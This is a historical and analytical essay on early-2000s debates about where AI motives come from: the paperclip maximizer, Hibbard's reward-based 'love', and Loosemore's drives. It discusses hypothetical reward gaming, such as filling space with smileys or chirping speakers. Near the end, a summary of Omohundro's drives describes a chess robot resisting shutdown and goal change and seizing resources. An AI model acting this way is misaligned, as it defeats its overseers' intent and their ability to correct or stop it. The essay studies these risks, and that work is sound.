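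The late 2002 date is harder to check. A reader of Yudkowsky's post found a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence, and would offer his ideas to anyone with at least a hundred million dollars a year to spend on it. The reader could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote the message before or after the realization, and it would make sense either way. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky admits that "Memory fades" and recalls that in 2001 he had shifted his beliefs gradually without ever saying outright that he had been wrong, so there may have been no public turning point.

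In 2008 he remembered his younger self as assuming that any progress towards superintelligence was purely good and carried no danger. That may describe him at sixteen, but not by 1998, when he wrote "we're dead" about one possible outcome. The following year he put the odds at even. He had seen a danger to humanity by then, but he continued with the same plan.

On 29 December 2004, Yudkowsky wrote on the SL4 mailing list that he would have been just as wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences if nobody on the Extropians list had argued with him. He blamed the mistake on his parents and "a number of annoying other people", who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this cliché was false of humans, and defending himself against it had left him prone to the later mistake about AIs.

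If he was right, the list's fiercest critic of anthropomorphism had based his own main forecast on human beings. The explanation has some support, because he hinted in 1996 that intelligence and good values might not be separate in human experience. The hint suggests that he already disputed the cliché, but not that disputing it led him astray.

He later identified the flaw in the argument as well as its origin. In 1998 he had argued that a machine with no goals would have a reason to look for one. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he wrote that he had once been sure that even "a ghost of perfect emptiness" would see that it ought to think about morality. But thinking means running a particular computation, and an empty mind has no reason to run one computation rather than another. Suppose that a machine has to pick the right goal from a thousand, with no information about what makes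 a goal right. Even after a century of calculation, its chance of picking correctly would be one in a thousand, the same as if it drew lots. To do better, it needs an initial standard that somebody has provided.

### Who first said "paperclips"?

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky described to the Extropians list the kind of AI he now feared. He expected hostile AIs to have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He still used the word "hostile", although nothing in the description involves hostility. The example also answers his 1998 question of whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, since a solar system full of paperclips would not be something greater.

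Bostrom (2003) used the same example that summer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describing a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into factories. He presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, more than four months after Yudkowsky's post, but he must have written it some time earlier. The paper cites Yudkowsky for two other things and credits nobody for the paperclip example.

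Reference pages have given different origins for the paperclip maximizer. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom's paper with the first description. An earlier version of Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* traced the idea to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, but an editor replaced this with a mention by Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. In January 2026 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist who had been active on the list, debated AI online with Yudkowsky, More and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that he might have originated the example.

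Yudkowsky made the earliest known public reference and Bostrom gave the first known explanation, but an earlier conversation with Sandberg or someone else remains possible. The idea is older than the word, since in September 1998 Bostrom had already described a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches.

People also disagree about what the example was meant to illustrate. Many readers took it to be about a machine told to make paperclips. According to GreaterWrong's *paperclip maximizer* page, Yudkowsky later said he had meant an AI that people give some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. His sentence from March 2003 is too short to support either reading. His 2004 paper shows that he had the second idea by then. It describes an AI trained to make humans smile that acquires a goal it can satisfy by covering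 the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Bostrom didn't write about an order for paperclips either. He blamed "a big mistake" by well-meaning programmers in designing the goal system, which could cover both cases.

### Why the goal looks stupid

A machine clever enough to take a planet apart could still care only about paperclips. LessWrong Wiki acknowledges that this behaviour looks more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence. It would be stupid in a human, who would lose life, love, variety and most other things that humans value. The machine values none of these, so it loses nothing by its own standard.

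The standard can be quite precise. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine as one that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, counting each paperclip by the number of seconds it lasts. Ten paperclips that each last a century are worth 1,000 paperclip-years, while a million that rust away within an hour are worth only about 114. A machine that chose the million would be making a mistake, which a more intelligent machine would avoid. Greater intelligence would also help it find ore, earn money and foresee attempts to stop it. But getting better at comparing the two piles would not give it a reason to stop judging outcomes by paperclips.

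Yudkowsky had already drawn the necessary distinction in March 2000. After repeatedly using the word "stupid" in an argument with den Otter, he explained that he meant it in a technical sense, for reasoning too poor to be plausible at the level of intelligence in question, such as pursuing a subgoal that interferes with its own supergoal. By that definition, a paperclip machine would be stupid if it melted down its stock for no purpose, but not if it melted down a hospital to make more paperclips.

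Someone who believes in objective morality can accept the paperclip example. Making paperclips out of hospitals may be wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on human opinion, and the machine may even know this. The example requires only that the machine could know it without caring. It is weaker as a forecast, because it shows only that such a mind is possible. To show that anybody was likely to build one, Yudkowsky and Bostrom needed the further claim that ordinary attempts to give a machine good goals would go wrong in a similar way.

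### Bostrom's willing servant

Bostrom introduced the paperclips as one of two examples of motives unlike ours. The other was a machine whose supergoal is to serve humanity, or one particular person, and which has no wish to rebel or to "liberate" itself. He wrote that humans are rarely willing slaves, but that such a machine is not implausible. The two examples balance each other, since if a machine need not resent servitude, it also need not care about the people it serves. Bostrom called anthropomorphizing superintelligence "a most fecund source of misconceptions". He added that an artificial mind might easily avoid some human errors but make others that "not even the most hapless human would make".

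Bostrom also separated moral knowledge from moral motivation, which Yudkowsky had conflated in the 1990s. He expected a superintelligence to answer ethical questions better than people, insofar as reasoning and evidence can settle them. He suggested asking it how we would judge various outcomes if we had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. But he wrote that its designers would have to specify its original motivations, so a machine might answer every ethical question correctly and still have making paperclips as its goal.

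Bostrom thought a machine that started out friendly would stay friendly, for the same reason that the malaria program would keep its goal. He did not extend this reasoning to humans, who have competing drives that change with their circumstances and may have no top goal, so they can drift from one set of values to another without deciding to. He therefore recommended building a superintelligence with a single, explicit top goal. Engineers would have to design this stability, and it would make choosing the wrong goal more dangerous, because the paperclip machine would be equally stable.

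Despite these concerns, Bostrom concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. If, for example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving nanotechnology and a 50% chance of surviving superintelligence, the overall chance is 50% if superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the chance is 40%. But waiting would be better if researchers learned enough during the delay to raise the chance of surviving superintelligence to 70%, which would make the overall chance 56%.

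### "A Really Powerful Optimization Process"

Near the start of his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky warned that the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence", which he still used, were misleading, and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. An optimization process is, roughly, anything that steers events towards outcomes that score highly on some measure. Natural selection is one example, and few people expect it to feel gratitude or resentment. Yudkowsky did not object to the word "mind", which he used in the same paper for what programmers would build.

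Yudkowsky gave no explicit argument for the term "optimization process", but it has a clear use. It leads people to ask what the system optimizes, whereas calling the system an intelligence invites them to imagine a clever person and fill in the rest of the personality. The idea apparently helped Yudkowsky himself. According to a summary of *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he realized his mistakes when he imagined an optimization process. This also fits his December 2004 message, in which he said that he had called superhuman minds unpredictable when intelligence was still "a sacred mystery" to him.

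Calling the AI a "Really Powerful Optimization Process" did not end every objection. Yudkowsky twice had to insist that such a process "is not a god". Samantha Atkins told him that even if he called it an optimizing process, and whether or not it was a "parent", it would still be an alien gift that fixed humanity's problems from outside. Atkins was objecting to dependence, and people can depend on a machine that has no personality. Yudkowsky answered that humans would have built it to fix those problems, so people could regard this as humanity solving them indirectly.

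The paper also found anthropomorphism in plans for making AI safe. Yudkowsky complained that people who wanted to give an AI ten commandments, or four great moral principles, were imagining their effect on an attentive human student, who already has hundreds of drives that supply the common sense a commandment leaves out. He represented these drives as a sum, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅, and supposed that ten commandments somehow gave the AI rough copies of the first ten. Even if the copies were perfect, the AI would give no weight to the other 235. It would choose a plan that scores 10 on the first ten and −1,000 on the rest over one that scores 9 and 0, even though the full human sum is −990 for the first plan and 9 for the second.

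This is a strong objection to a short list of fixed goals. It is weaker against a machine that understands people well enough to work out what its instructions were meant to achieve, and whose goal is to follow that intention. Yudkowsky's own proposal needed such a machine. He wanted an AI that would model human minds and work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. Helping Fred means giving him box B, where the diamond is. On harder questions, the AI would have to predict how Fred's moral opinions would develop. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it was supposed to shut down safely and visibly.

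In 1996 the hope was that a machine would become good by becoming intelligent. Yudkowsky had given that up and now expected people to become better as they learned more. He wanted the machine to calculate where that would lead. Reasoning from human beings is appropriate for a forecast about human beings, but the forecast could still be wrong. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people care about kindness, in which case the majority might approve rules that allowed torture. He thought the method would bring out what is best in human nature, but wrote, "I'm not sure about this part."

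He had also changed his mind about which disasters were likely. In 1996 he had cited Williamson's "With Folded Hands" to show what a permanent goal of protecting people might lead to. By 2004 he thought careless builders would rarely get that far, because programmers would have to solve hard technical problems to make even Williamson's smothering robots, which keep people alive. "Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya," he wrote. He thought the builders' motives made little difference. If terrorists wrote an AI, he expected it to fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, but he worried more about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, because he thought they were far more likely to build one first.

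## 2003 to 2007: rival accounts of where a machine's motives come from

By 2004 Yudkowsky expected careless builders to produce a machine that would kill everyone without malice. Several people in the same circles disagreed with him about where a machine's motives would come from. Bill Hibbard thought machines would learn their motives from rewards. Richard Loosemore thought engineers would have to build a separate system of drives, which the machine could later revise. J. Storrs Hall expected evolution and trade to favour machines that behaved well, and Russell Wallace expected software to keep developing in whatever way made it useful to people.

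These people largely agreed with Yudkowsky that human instincts would not appear in a machine unaided, as his argument from complex adaptations held, and each of them proposed a cause for the motives they expected. He therefore could not answer them just by calling them anthropomorphic, although some still reasoned from humans at the most important step of their arguments.

### A mother's love as a specification

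Hibbard, who worked on computer visualization at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published his proposal, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), in a computer graphics magazine. He rejected Asimov's laws because laws are always ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He argued that intelligent minds learn, and that learning needs values that reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. In people these values are emotions, so he wanted engineers to give machines the emotion of "unconditional love for all humans".

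First, simple machines would learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into far more intelligent machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were unhappy. These machines would also learn to predict happiness, so that they could work towards it in advance.

Hibbard's "love" was something for engineers to build, although the word sounds like a projected feeling. He took a mother as his model because she values each child and concentrates on whichever needs her most. A machine that maximized average happiness might instead let unhappy people die. Suppose three people score 9, 8 and 1 out of 10 for happiness, an average of 6. If the unhappiest dies, the average rises to 8.5. Hibbard later suggested that the machine should keep counting the dead at the lowest possible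 value (0 here), which would bring the average down to about 5.7. This removes the incentive to kill, but it also gives the machine a strong reason to keep people alive even against their will.

In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002), Hibbard wrote that natural selection had necessarily made animals selfish but that designers should leave selfishness out of machines. A machine would still want to improve its own predictions, for example, because better predictions would help it serve people. He considered such interests safe because they were subordinate to human ones, but they were safe only if the machine was really pursuing human happiness.

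He distrusted uploads more than designed machines because people who moved into computers would bring their selfishness with them. He hoped hard-wired love would gradually train it out of them.

### Who would choose the rewards

In May 2003 Hibbard posted a critique of Yudkowsky's work to SL4 and another list. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003) argued that a machine's values would come from whoever paid for it. Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing billions of dollars. Companies would reward these AIs for profit, and governments would reward them for political and military power. Researchers with better intentions would publish their ideas, sell them or have them seized, so only a public movement and a regulator could force the owners to protect everybody else. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* had left the meaning of terms such as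 "good" and "mistaken" to programmers or to the AI itself, and Hibbard thought wealthy organizations would define them to suit themselves.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger was doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who thought the main question was who gave the AI its orders would not understand AI well enough to make it obey, so people who fought over its values would be fighting over who got to commit suicide. He called his book "confessedly incomplete", but he doubted that officials could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. He also expected one AI to improve itself very rapidly, whereas Hibbard's politics seemed to him to assume that everyone's AIs would improve at about the same rate.

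Hibbard's forecast depends on human greed and ambition, which is legitimate because humans would choose the rewards. Yudkowsky's reply also depends on human nature. He found it hard to believe that anyone who could give a machine a full understanding of morality would use that skill for something "so small and mean". Although he no longer believed that intelligence makes machines good, he still expected a certain kind of understanding to do this for engineers. That is more reasonable to expect of engineers than of machines, because engineers start with human sympathies, but a single gifted and ruthless engineer would refute it. A greedy company might also hire engineers who understood morality much better than its directors did.

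### Smiles and smiley faces

In 2004, Hibbard's *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* replaced the hard-wired detector in his earlier design with two simultaneous kinds of learning. The recognition processes would keep learning who is human and who is happy, and would earn a reward when the people they currently recognized agreed with them. The action processes would learn how to behave, and would earn a reward when the recognition processes currently judged people to be happy. Hibbard compared this to the way people keep learning to read one another's expressions. The design can adapt to a changing world, but it lets the people whom the machine already recognizes decide who else counts as human, so their agreement might reinforce an early mistake.

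In 2006 Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 proposal in a draft chapter on the risks of AI. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognize smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it would, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys, much as in his 2004 paper. He compared the network to one in a possibly apocryphal story, which the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but which learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

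In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard complained that the example absurdly assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that the machine could easily tell them apart. Any computer can tell two different pictures apart by comparing them. What matters is whether it puts them in the categories that its programmers intended. He imagined training a machine on 15 examples, of which three are human smiles and the other 12 are dogs, cats, boats and a car. It later meets 18 new things, including two human smiles and three smileys. At least two rules fit the training perfectly:

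| Rule the machine learns | Training examples it gets right | New things it counts as smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Human smiles only | 15 of 15 | 2 |
| Anything shaped like a smile | 15 of 15 | 5 |

A more intelligent machine could study the 18 new things more closely, but it could not learn from them which rule the programmers had wanted. The programmers might also not notice the problem in time. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky pointed out that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody would get the chance to correct it for liking them. By the time it could make them, the reward from a vast number of smileys would outweigh people's frowns.

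Hibbard replied on 15 June that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm. The term describes the problem of learning behaviour from rewards, which many methods might solve. His examples were evolution, in which survival rewards useful mutations, and the scientific method. He was right that the failure of one simple network does not discredit the whole approach. But with any method, somebody has to tie the reward to something the machine can detect, and Yudkowsky's objection is about that connection.

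His stronger answer was that people largely agree about what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to share this consensus. Yudkowsky had already considered that version and imagined the machine filling space with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!". The machine might know that no human had agreed with it, but as with the malaria program and its counter of cured patients, the knowledge would make no difference if the reward rule counted the chirps.

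Here Hibbard did rely on the human comparison, reasoning that human brains learn by reinforcement and agree on categories, so a superintelligence that learned by reinforcement would agree with them too. His own 2004 paper suggests a gap in this argument. In it, he wrote that evolution gave human brains biases about the world that guide their learning, and that an artificial brain would have to get such biases from AI research. People may agree about smiles partly because they share these biases, and a machine without them could learn different categories from the same examples.

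By then both men had moved away from their 2001 designs. Hibbard said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his old paper. Yudkowsky could not think offhand of any proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other approaches.

### Drives beneath the intellect

Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, proposed a different model on SL4 in August 2005. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) assumed that a seed AI would need an intellect and, underneath it, a motivational system that determined what gave the AI pleasure. The AI's default motive would be curiosity, because otherwise "it just lies in the crib and dribbles". He denied that this was "mere naive anthropomorphism" and said he had scientific reasons for thinking such a design necessary, but he left the argument for another occasion.

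Loosemore was right that a machine needs some motive to get started, and that point doesn't depend on anything about babies. The malaria program would also do nothing if nobody had given it a goal. But it could investigate mosquitoes without enjoying the work, so Loosemore had not shown that the motive must be curiosity or must involve pleasure.

Loosemore's more important claim was that an AI that understood its own motives could escape them. Another subscriber, Brian Atkins, had asked when in its processing a machine that wanted only paperclips would decide to override that goal. Loosemore answered that under stress he sometimes shouted at his son and regretted it afterwards, and that he would gladly have switched off his anger for good. He said this wish came from "pure self-knowledge" and not from any further motive.

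The argument depends here on the comparison with humans, but the comparison does not support the conclusion. A father who regrets shouting at his son presumably loves him, or at least wants to be a better father. Someone who understood his own anger equally well but enjoyed frightening children would not want to get rid of it. The example therefore supports Atkins, because it shows one motive overriding another, and the paperclip machine has no second motive.

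Loosemore then imagined an AI that examines its blueprint and finds that curiosity is its only motive. It realizes it could redesign itself to enjoy anything, from compassion to making paperclips. He warned readers not to patronize the machine by assuming it would just do whatever felt good, a mistake he called "reverse-anthropomorphizing". In his view, it would see that possible motives fall into two classes, like mathematical series that converge or diverge. Compassion for sentient beings is convergent because it limits what the machine might later turn itself into. Murder, paperclips and complete indifference are divergent because any of them could eventually lead to the end of all sentient life, which is rare and fragile.

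Loosemore thought the machine would lean slightly towards compassion. It would understand that its thoughts and feelings were the products of earlier sentient beings, "so it will side with the sentients". It would then shut down rival AIs until it could make them compassionate too.

But he had also said that the machine would face this choice "with no criteria either way". If it had no criteria, it would have no reason to prefer what is rare or to side with those who made it. The idea that it would side with its makers is a new form of Lorrey's debt to one's creators. The machine does have one criterion, because it is curious. A curious machine might keep people because they are more interesting to study than dust, but it might equally experiment on them.

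In October Loosemore proposed testing such questions by building many small minds with different motivational systems, putting them in simple virtual worlds and watching how they cooperated, responded to threats and broke down. Michael Wilson, another SL4 subscriber, called this part of the plan not unreasonable but "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic". He thought that trial and error would probably get everyone killed and that human-like minds were a bad place to start. He also cited an earlier argument that a human-like mind would lose any safety advantage if the copy was imperfect. Small, weak minds in a sealed simulation would not endanger anybody, so Wilson's case depends on the later step of applying the results to a powerful mind. Yudkowsky's point about smileys is relevant here, since a small mind might behave well only because it lacked the opportunity to do anything else.

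### The maverick nanny

Loosemore returned to the subject nine years later at an AI conference. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he attacked stories in which a machine told to make people happy puts them all on a drug drip or rewires their brains. He wrote that people would question the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed this, so it was odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing it.

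He traced these stories to the assumption that an AI would have a design he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine reasons with explicit statements about the world, has goals written as the same kind of statement, and chooses whatever action scores highest on a single measure. In the alternative, which he called Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its motives would work the same way, so no single badly worded goal could control its behavior. He wrote that nobody had built a logical AI with general intelligence, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were all swarm intelligences.

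Loosemore also argued that a logical AI of the dangerous kind would contradict itself. It would know that its reasoning was fallible, yet when its programmers told it that the drip plan resulted from a design error, it would have to reply "I don't care" and so treat its own conclusions as infallible. He expected the machine to notice this contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the essay on LessWrong, he said only that the machine would make itself "(probably) safer".

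He called the charge of anthropomorphism a "red herring", because he was asking only for logical consistency and assuming nothing about human values. That describes the argument fairly, but the contradiction isn't there. A reader responding online to the passage headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* suggested that the real issue was "goal infallibility". A machine can doubt any of its beliefs without treating its goal as possibly mistaken. The nanny could agree that its programmers had meant something else, that they had made an error and that it might be wrong about how drugs affect the brain, all without acquiring a new goal. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) similarly answered the idea that a capable AI would not make "dumb mistakes" by pointing out that a powerful optimizer may still have goals that differ from ours.

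The argument for swarms is better. Yudkowsky had objected in 2004 that ten commandments would leave out hundreds of other human drives, and a design that balances thousands of weak constraints might leave out fewer. The seven billion human examples show that this kind of mind can be intelligent, and perhaps that many small motives can keep one another in check. But their constraints all came from human evolution and upbringing, so they don't show what a swarm would do if its constraints came from elsewhere.

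### Better morals than ours

Hall, an engineer and writer on nanotechnology, was the most optimistic of the group. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, he argued that people have become more moral mainly because they have become smarter, and that machines could go further. Human genes have hardly changed in forty thousand years, he reasoned, yet people who once lived in small warring tribes now form peaceful societies that span continents. He inferred that better ideas had made the difference, and he expected AIs to consist entirely of human ideas. He added that criminals tend to have lower IQs, and that intelligent people are more likely to see that honesty benefits them in the long run.

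The history is decent evidence that ideas can improve behaviour without any change in biology. But those ideas worked on people who already had some sympathy and who usually lived among others strong enough to retaliate. The statistics about criminals have the same limitation, and they may partly reflect that clever criminals are harder to catch. Using this evidence to claim that smarter beings behave better repeats the old argument from moral growth with more data. Yampolskiy answered the general claim in his survey by citing Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

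Hall also argued from the differences between machines and people. Children are born ready for the harshest surroundings and have to learn kindness, he wrote, whereas designers could make AIs nice from the start and let them learn selfishness only if they needed it. AIs could copy one another's experience directly. They would not need sexual jealousy, or the deference to rank that leads people to obey immoral orders. They could also do without the thirst for revenge, which evolved to make threats believable, because they could prove that they would keep their promises by showing others their code. These are good reasons to think that designers could leave out some human vices, but Hall recognized that they might not. He predicted that companies would build selfish AIs and that armies would give theirs different but equally disturbing motives.

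Hall wanted machines to keep good traits through repeated self-improvement, so he proposed starting them with "invariants", meaning traits that a mind would have no reason to remove. His candidates included intelligence, an understanding of economics and the ability to prove oneself trustworthy. A machine would keep these traits because they are useful for almost any purpose, but that means a machine with terrible goals would keep them too. Hall also listed self-interest, because a community can reward or punish a creature that has something to lose.

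He expected trade to protect people even from much more productive machines. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. After an eight-hour day, you have 64 widgets and Joe has eight doohickeys. You then give him 12 widgets for all eight doohickeys, which saves you half an hour and Joe four hours compared with making those goods yourselves.

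The sums are correct and would hold for any two traders, human or not. But trading saves you only half an hour, which is worth four widgets. If you were an AI, you could take over Joe's workbench, install a copy of yourself there and make another 64 widgets a day. Trade protects Joe only if something stops you from doing this. Hall mentioned the problem under "The Bad News", warning that differences in ability among AIs might be large enough to remove the pressure to cooperate. He relied on a slow transition to limit the problem, estimating that a full decade would pass between the first general AIs and ones significantly more capable than humans.

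He wrote that even in his good outcome, where machines became more honest and caring than people, they might refuse to deal with us, and that we would deserve it.

### Inviting AIs into civilization

The science-fiction writer David Brin shared Hall's hope that society could civilize its machines, but he did not expect them to be wiser than people. Hall quoted Brin, and an objection from the futurist Michael Anissimov, in *Mind Children*, a Foresight Institute blog post from around 2008. Brin observed that every generation produces helpless new beings who may grow stronger and more brilliant than their parents. He thought all minds were prone to delusion and could not cure themselves, so societies had learned to make people check one another's errors, a practice he called "Reciprocal Accountability". He wanted many great machine minds to compete under civil rules, each keeping the others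 honest, while ordinary humans watched in safety.

Anissimov called it "somewhat anthropomorphic" to assume that AIs would care if people extended a hand to them. Like Yudkowsky, he argued that the human response to such an invitation is a complex adaptation, which an AI would lack unless somebody built it in.

The objection works against the comparison with children, who want to belong. Hall accepted it but said that he and Brin were not relying on gratitude. He argued that the advantages of being part of civilization were so great that AIs would have "no other rational choice". This argument is better because it applies to any agent with something to gain, including the malaria program.

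But the rules would not necessarily protect humans. Powerful parties can hold one another to account and still agree to exploit everyone else. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments negotiated rules for claiming African territory without any Africans taking part. Machine minds might likewise settle their disputes peacefully and have no reason to include humans, unless some of them already cared about people or people still had something the machines could not easily take.

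### "Bearded or clean-shaven"

In May 2007 Brent Allsop asked people on extropy-chat to write down their views on Friendly AI. Wallace (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, replied that the whole question was anthropomorphic. His explanation of why people imagine "metal men with human psychology" was much like Yudkowsky's in 2001. Wallace argued that even experts assume an AI would have its own will and that others would have to decide whether to trust it.

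Wallace compared human-level AI to bird-level flight. An F-22 fighter flies far faster than any bird, but it cannot feed, repair or reproduce itself, and professional engineers would have no practical reason to make it do so. Similarly, computers far outperform people at arithmetic but fail at most other tasks. Wallace concluded that intelligence has a shape as well as a level, and that useful machines would never need to copy the whole human shape.

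He also argued that nobody can measure how intelligent a program is in general, only how well it does a particular job. Jobs come from the real world, which humans run, so humans would have to remain involved. Software would improve by becoming more useful to people at each step and would remain an extension of the human mind. He considered whether an AI was friendly to be as irrelevant as whether it was "bearded or clean-shaven".

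Wallace urged people to stop thinking of AI as a human child, a view that some AI developers did hold. Two months later, Reason (2007) quoted Sam Adams, who had led an IBM project to build an AI with the abilities of a three-year-old, as saying that the path humans had taken was the only one. Goertzel was working along similar lines.

Wallace's argument makes almost no use of the human comparison, and it is a good reason not to expect a resentful or ambitious machine. It gives much less reason to expect a harmless one. An F-22 can kill people without having motives. The traffic controller that runs over pedestrians would also be doing a job that humans had given it, and by Wallace's own measure it might be very intelligent at that job. The word "unfriendly" may suggest a human attitude, but asking whether a machine will do serious harm is not anthropomorphic.

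His claim that people would stay involved is also doubtful. A program that has to wait for approval at every step saves its owner less time than one that doesn't, so engineers who want useful software have a practical reason to let it act alone. Software that is useful to its owner may also be bad for everyone else, as spamming programs are.

The blogger Alexander Kruel later made a similar argument about the market. He wrote that new AIs would not survive development and sale unless they were better than other products at understanding and doing what people meant. Yampolskiy replied that being better than other products does not mean being good, and pointed to the poor quality of most existing software. Customer selection probably would remove programs that often misunderstood simple requests. But customers can reject only the faults they notice, and a machine that behaved well only because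 it had not yet had the chance to behave badly would sell as well as a safe one.

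## 2006 to 2014: how the debate became part of alignment theory

The draft that Hibbard attacked in June 2006 was a chapter Yudkowsky wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic book that Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers of SL4, extropy-chat and several other mailing lists to look for gross mistakes, and told anyone who linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the new chapter instead. Over the next few years, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made arguments like those from the lists in papers that other researchers could cite.

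On the mailing lists, critics of anthropomorphism had mostly discussed motives that a machine would lack. The papers also argued that nearly any capable machine would protect itself and gather resources, which seems similar to what the critics had told people not to expect.

### The monster and the torn dress

The chapter came out as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In it, Yudkowsky illustrated the argument from complex adaptations with a calculation. Suppose that a trait needs ten genes, and that half the population has each gene, independently of the others. Only one individual in 1,024 will have the whole trait. If 99% have each gene, about 90% will have the whole trait. He thought that people find it hard to notice traits they all share, so anthropologists don't excitedly report that a new tribe breathes air and tells stories.

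He also had experimental evidence, which the arguments on the lists had mostly lacked. In 1996 the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil tested people who firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. When they retold stories in which God saved somebody from drowning, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They also pictured something like a person, though less strongly than the first group.

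The experiment is good evidence that people can believe the right thing about a mind and still imagine it wrongly. But it was about location and attention, not motives. Its subjects were also retelling stories, whereas list members had days to check an argument before they posted it.

Yudkowsky illustrated anthropomorphic assumptions about motives with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably saw the woman as simply attractive and never considered the monster's tastes. If challenged, the artist might say that the alien would soon notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky called this reply a "fallacy-at-one-remove", because even if the alien could change its tastes, an alien that likes hard shells would have no reason to want to.

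The description fits Loosemore's curious machine, which examined its own blueprint and chose compassion. It also fits the Powers Yudkowsky imagined in 1996, which would erase their instincts and adopt the ethics he found compelling.

He went too far when he wrote that if a forecast begins as a projection, then projection is the cause of the belief and "no amount of rationalization will change that". This is true of the belief's origin, but somebody may still find a good argument for the belief later.

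Yudkowsky's own case against human comparisons rested on the number of possible minds. He described a map on which all humans occupy a tiny dot, and wrote that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than the reader has with a petunia. He concluded that this enormous space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". The size of the space alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because engineers do not pick designs at random. If they built only minds similar to human ones, comparisons with humans would often work, however many other minds were possible.

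The map does count against forecasts about AIs in general that are based only on their intelligence. Yudkowsky advised people to stop making claims about all possible minds and look for one design whose effects they could understand. A civil engineer can design a bridge that carries 30 tons without being able to say how much weight an arbitrary structure will bear.

Yudkowsky also argued that optimists and pessimists both make the mistake of assuming that an AI will do something because it can. His example was a superintelligence able to bake a cheesecake the size of a city, which would fill the future with giant cheesecakes only if it wanted to. People make the same mistake when they say that an AI will cure diseases because it could, or that it will abandon its goals because it can rewrite its code. He compared the second case to a pill that would make him enjoy murder, which he could swallow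 but would not knowingly take.

He conceded immediately afterwards that dividing a mind into capability and motive was "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one". He still preferred his 2004 term, "optimization process", because natural selection produces wings without any part of it wanting them. The concession is a slight problem for the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and goals as separate quantities.

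### A chess robot that resists shutdown

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the kind of general claim that Yudkowsky had warned against. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be there unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, in a ten-minute talk about a robot that wants only to play chess. His argument, from the transcript that Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*, runs as follows:

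1. The robot takes whatever action it expects to serve its goal of playing chess.
2. If somebody switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it will try to prevent that.
3. If somebody changes its goal, its future self will stop serving the present one, so it will guard the goal.
4. More matter, energy and computing time would help it play, so it will try to get them, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts.
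5. None of this depends on chess, so almost any other goal would have the same results.

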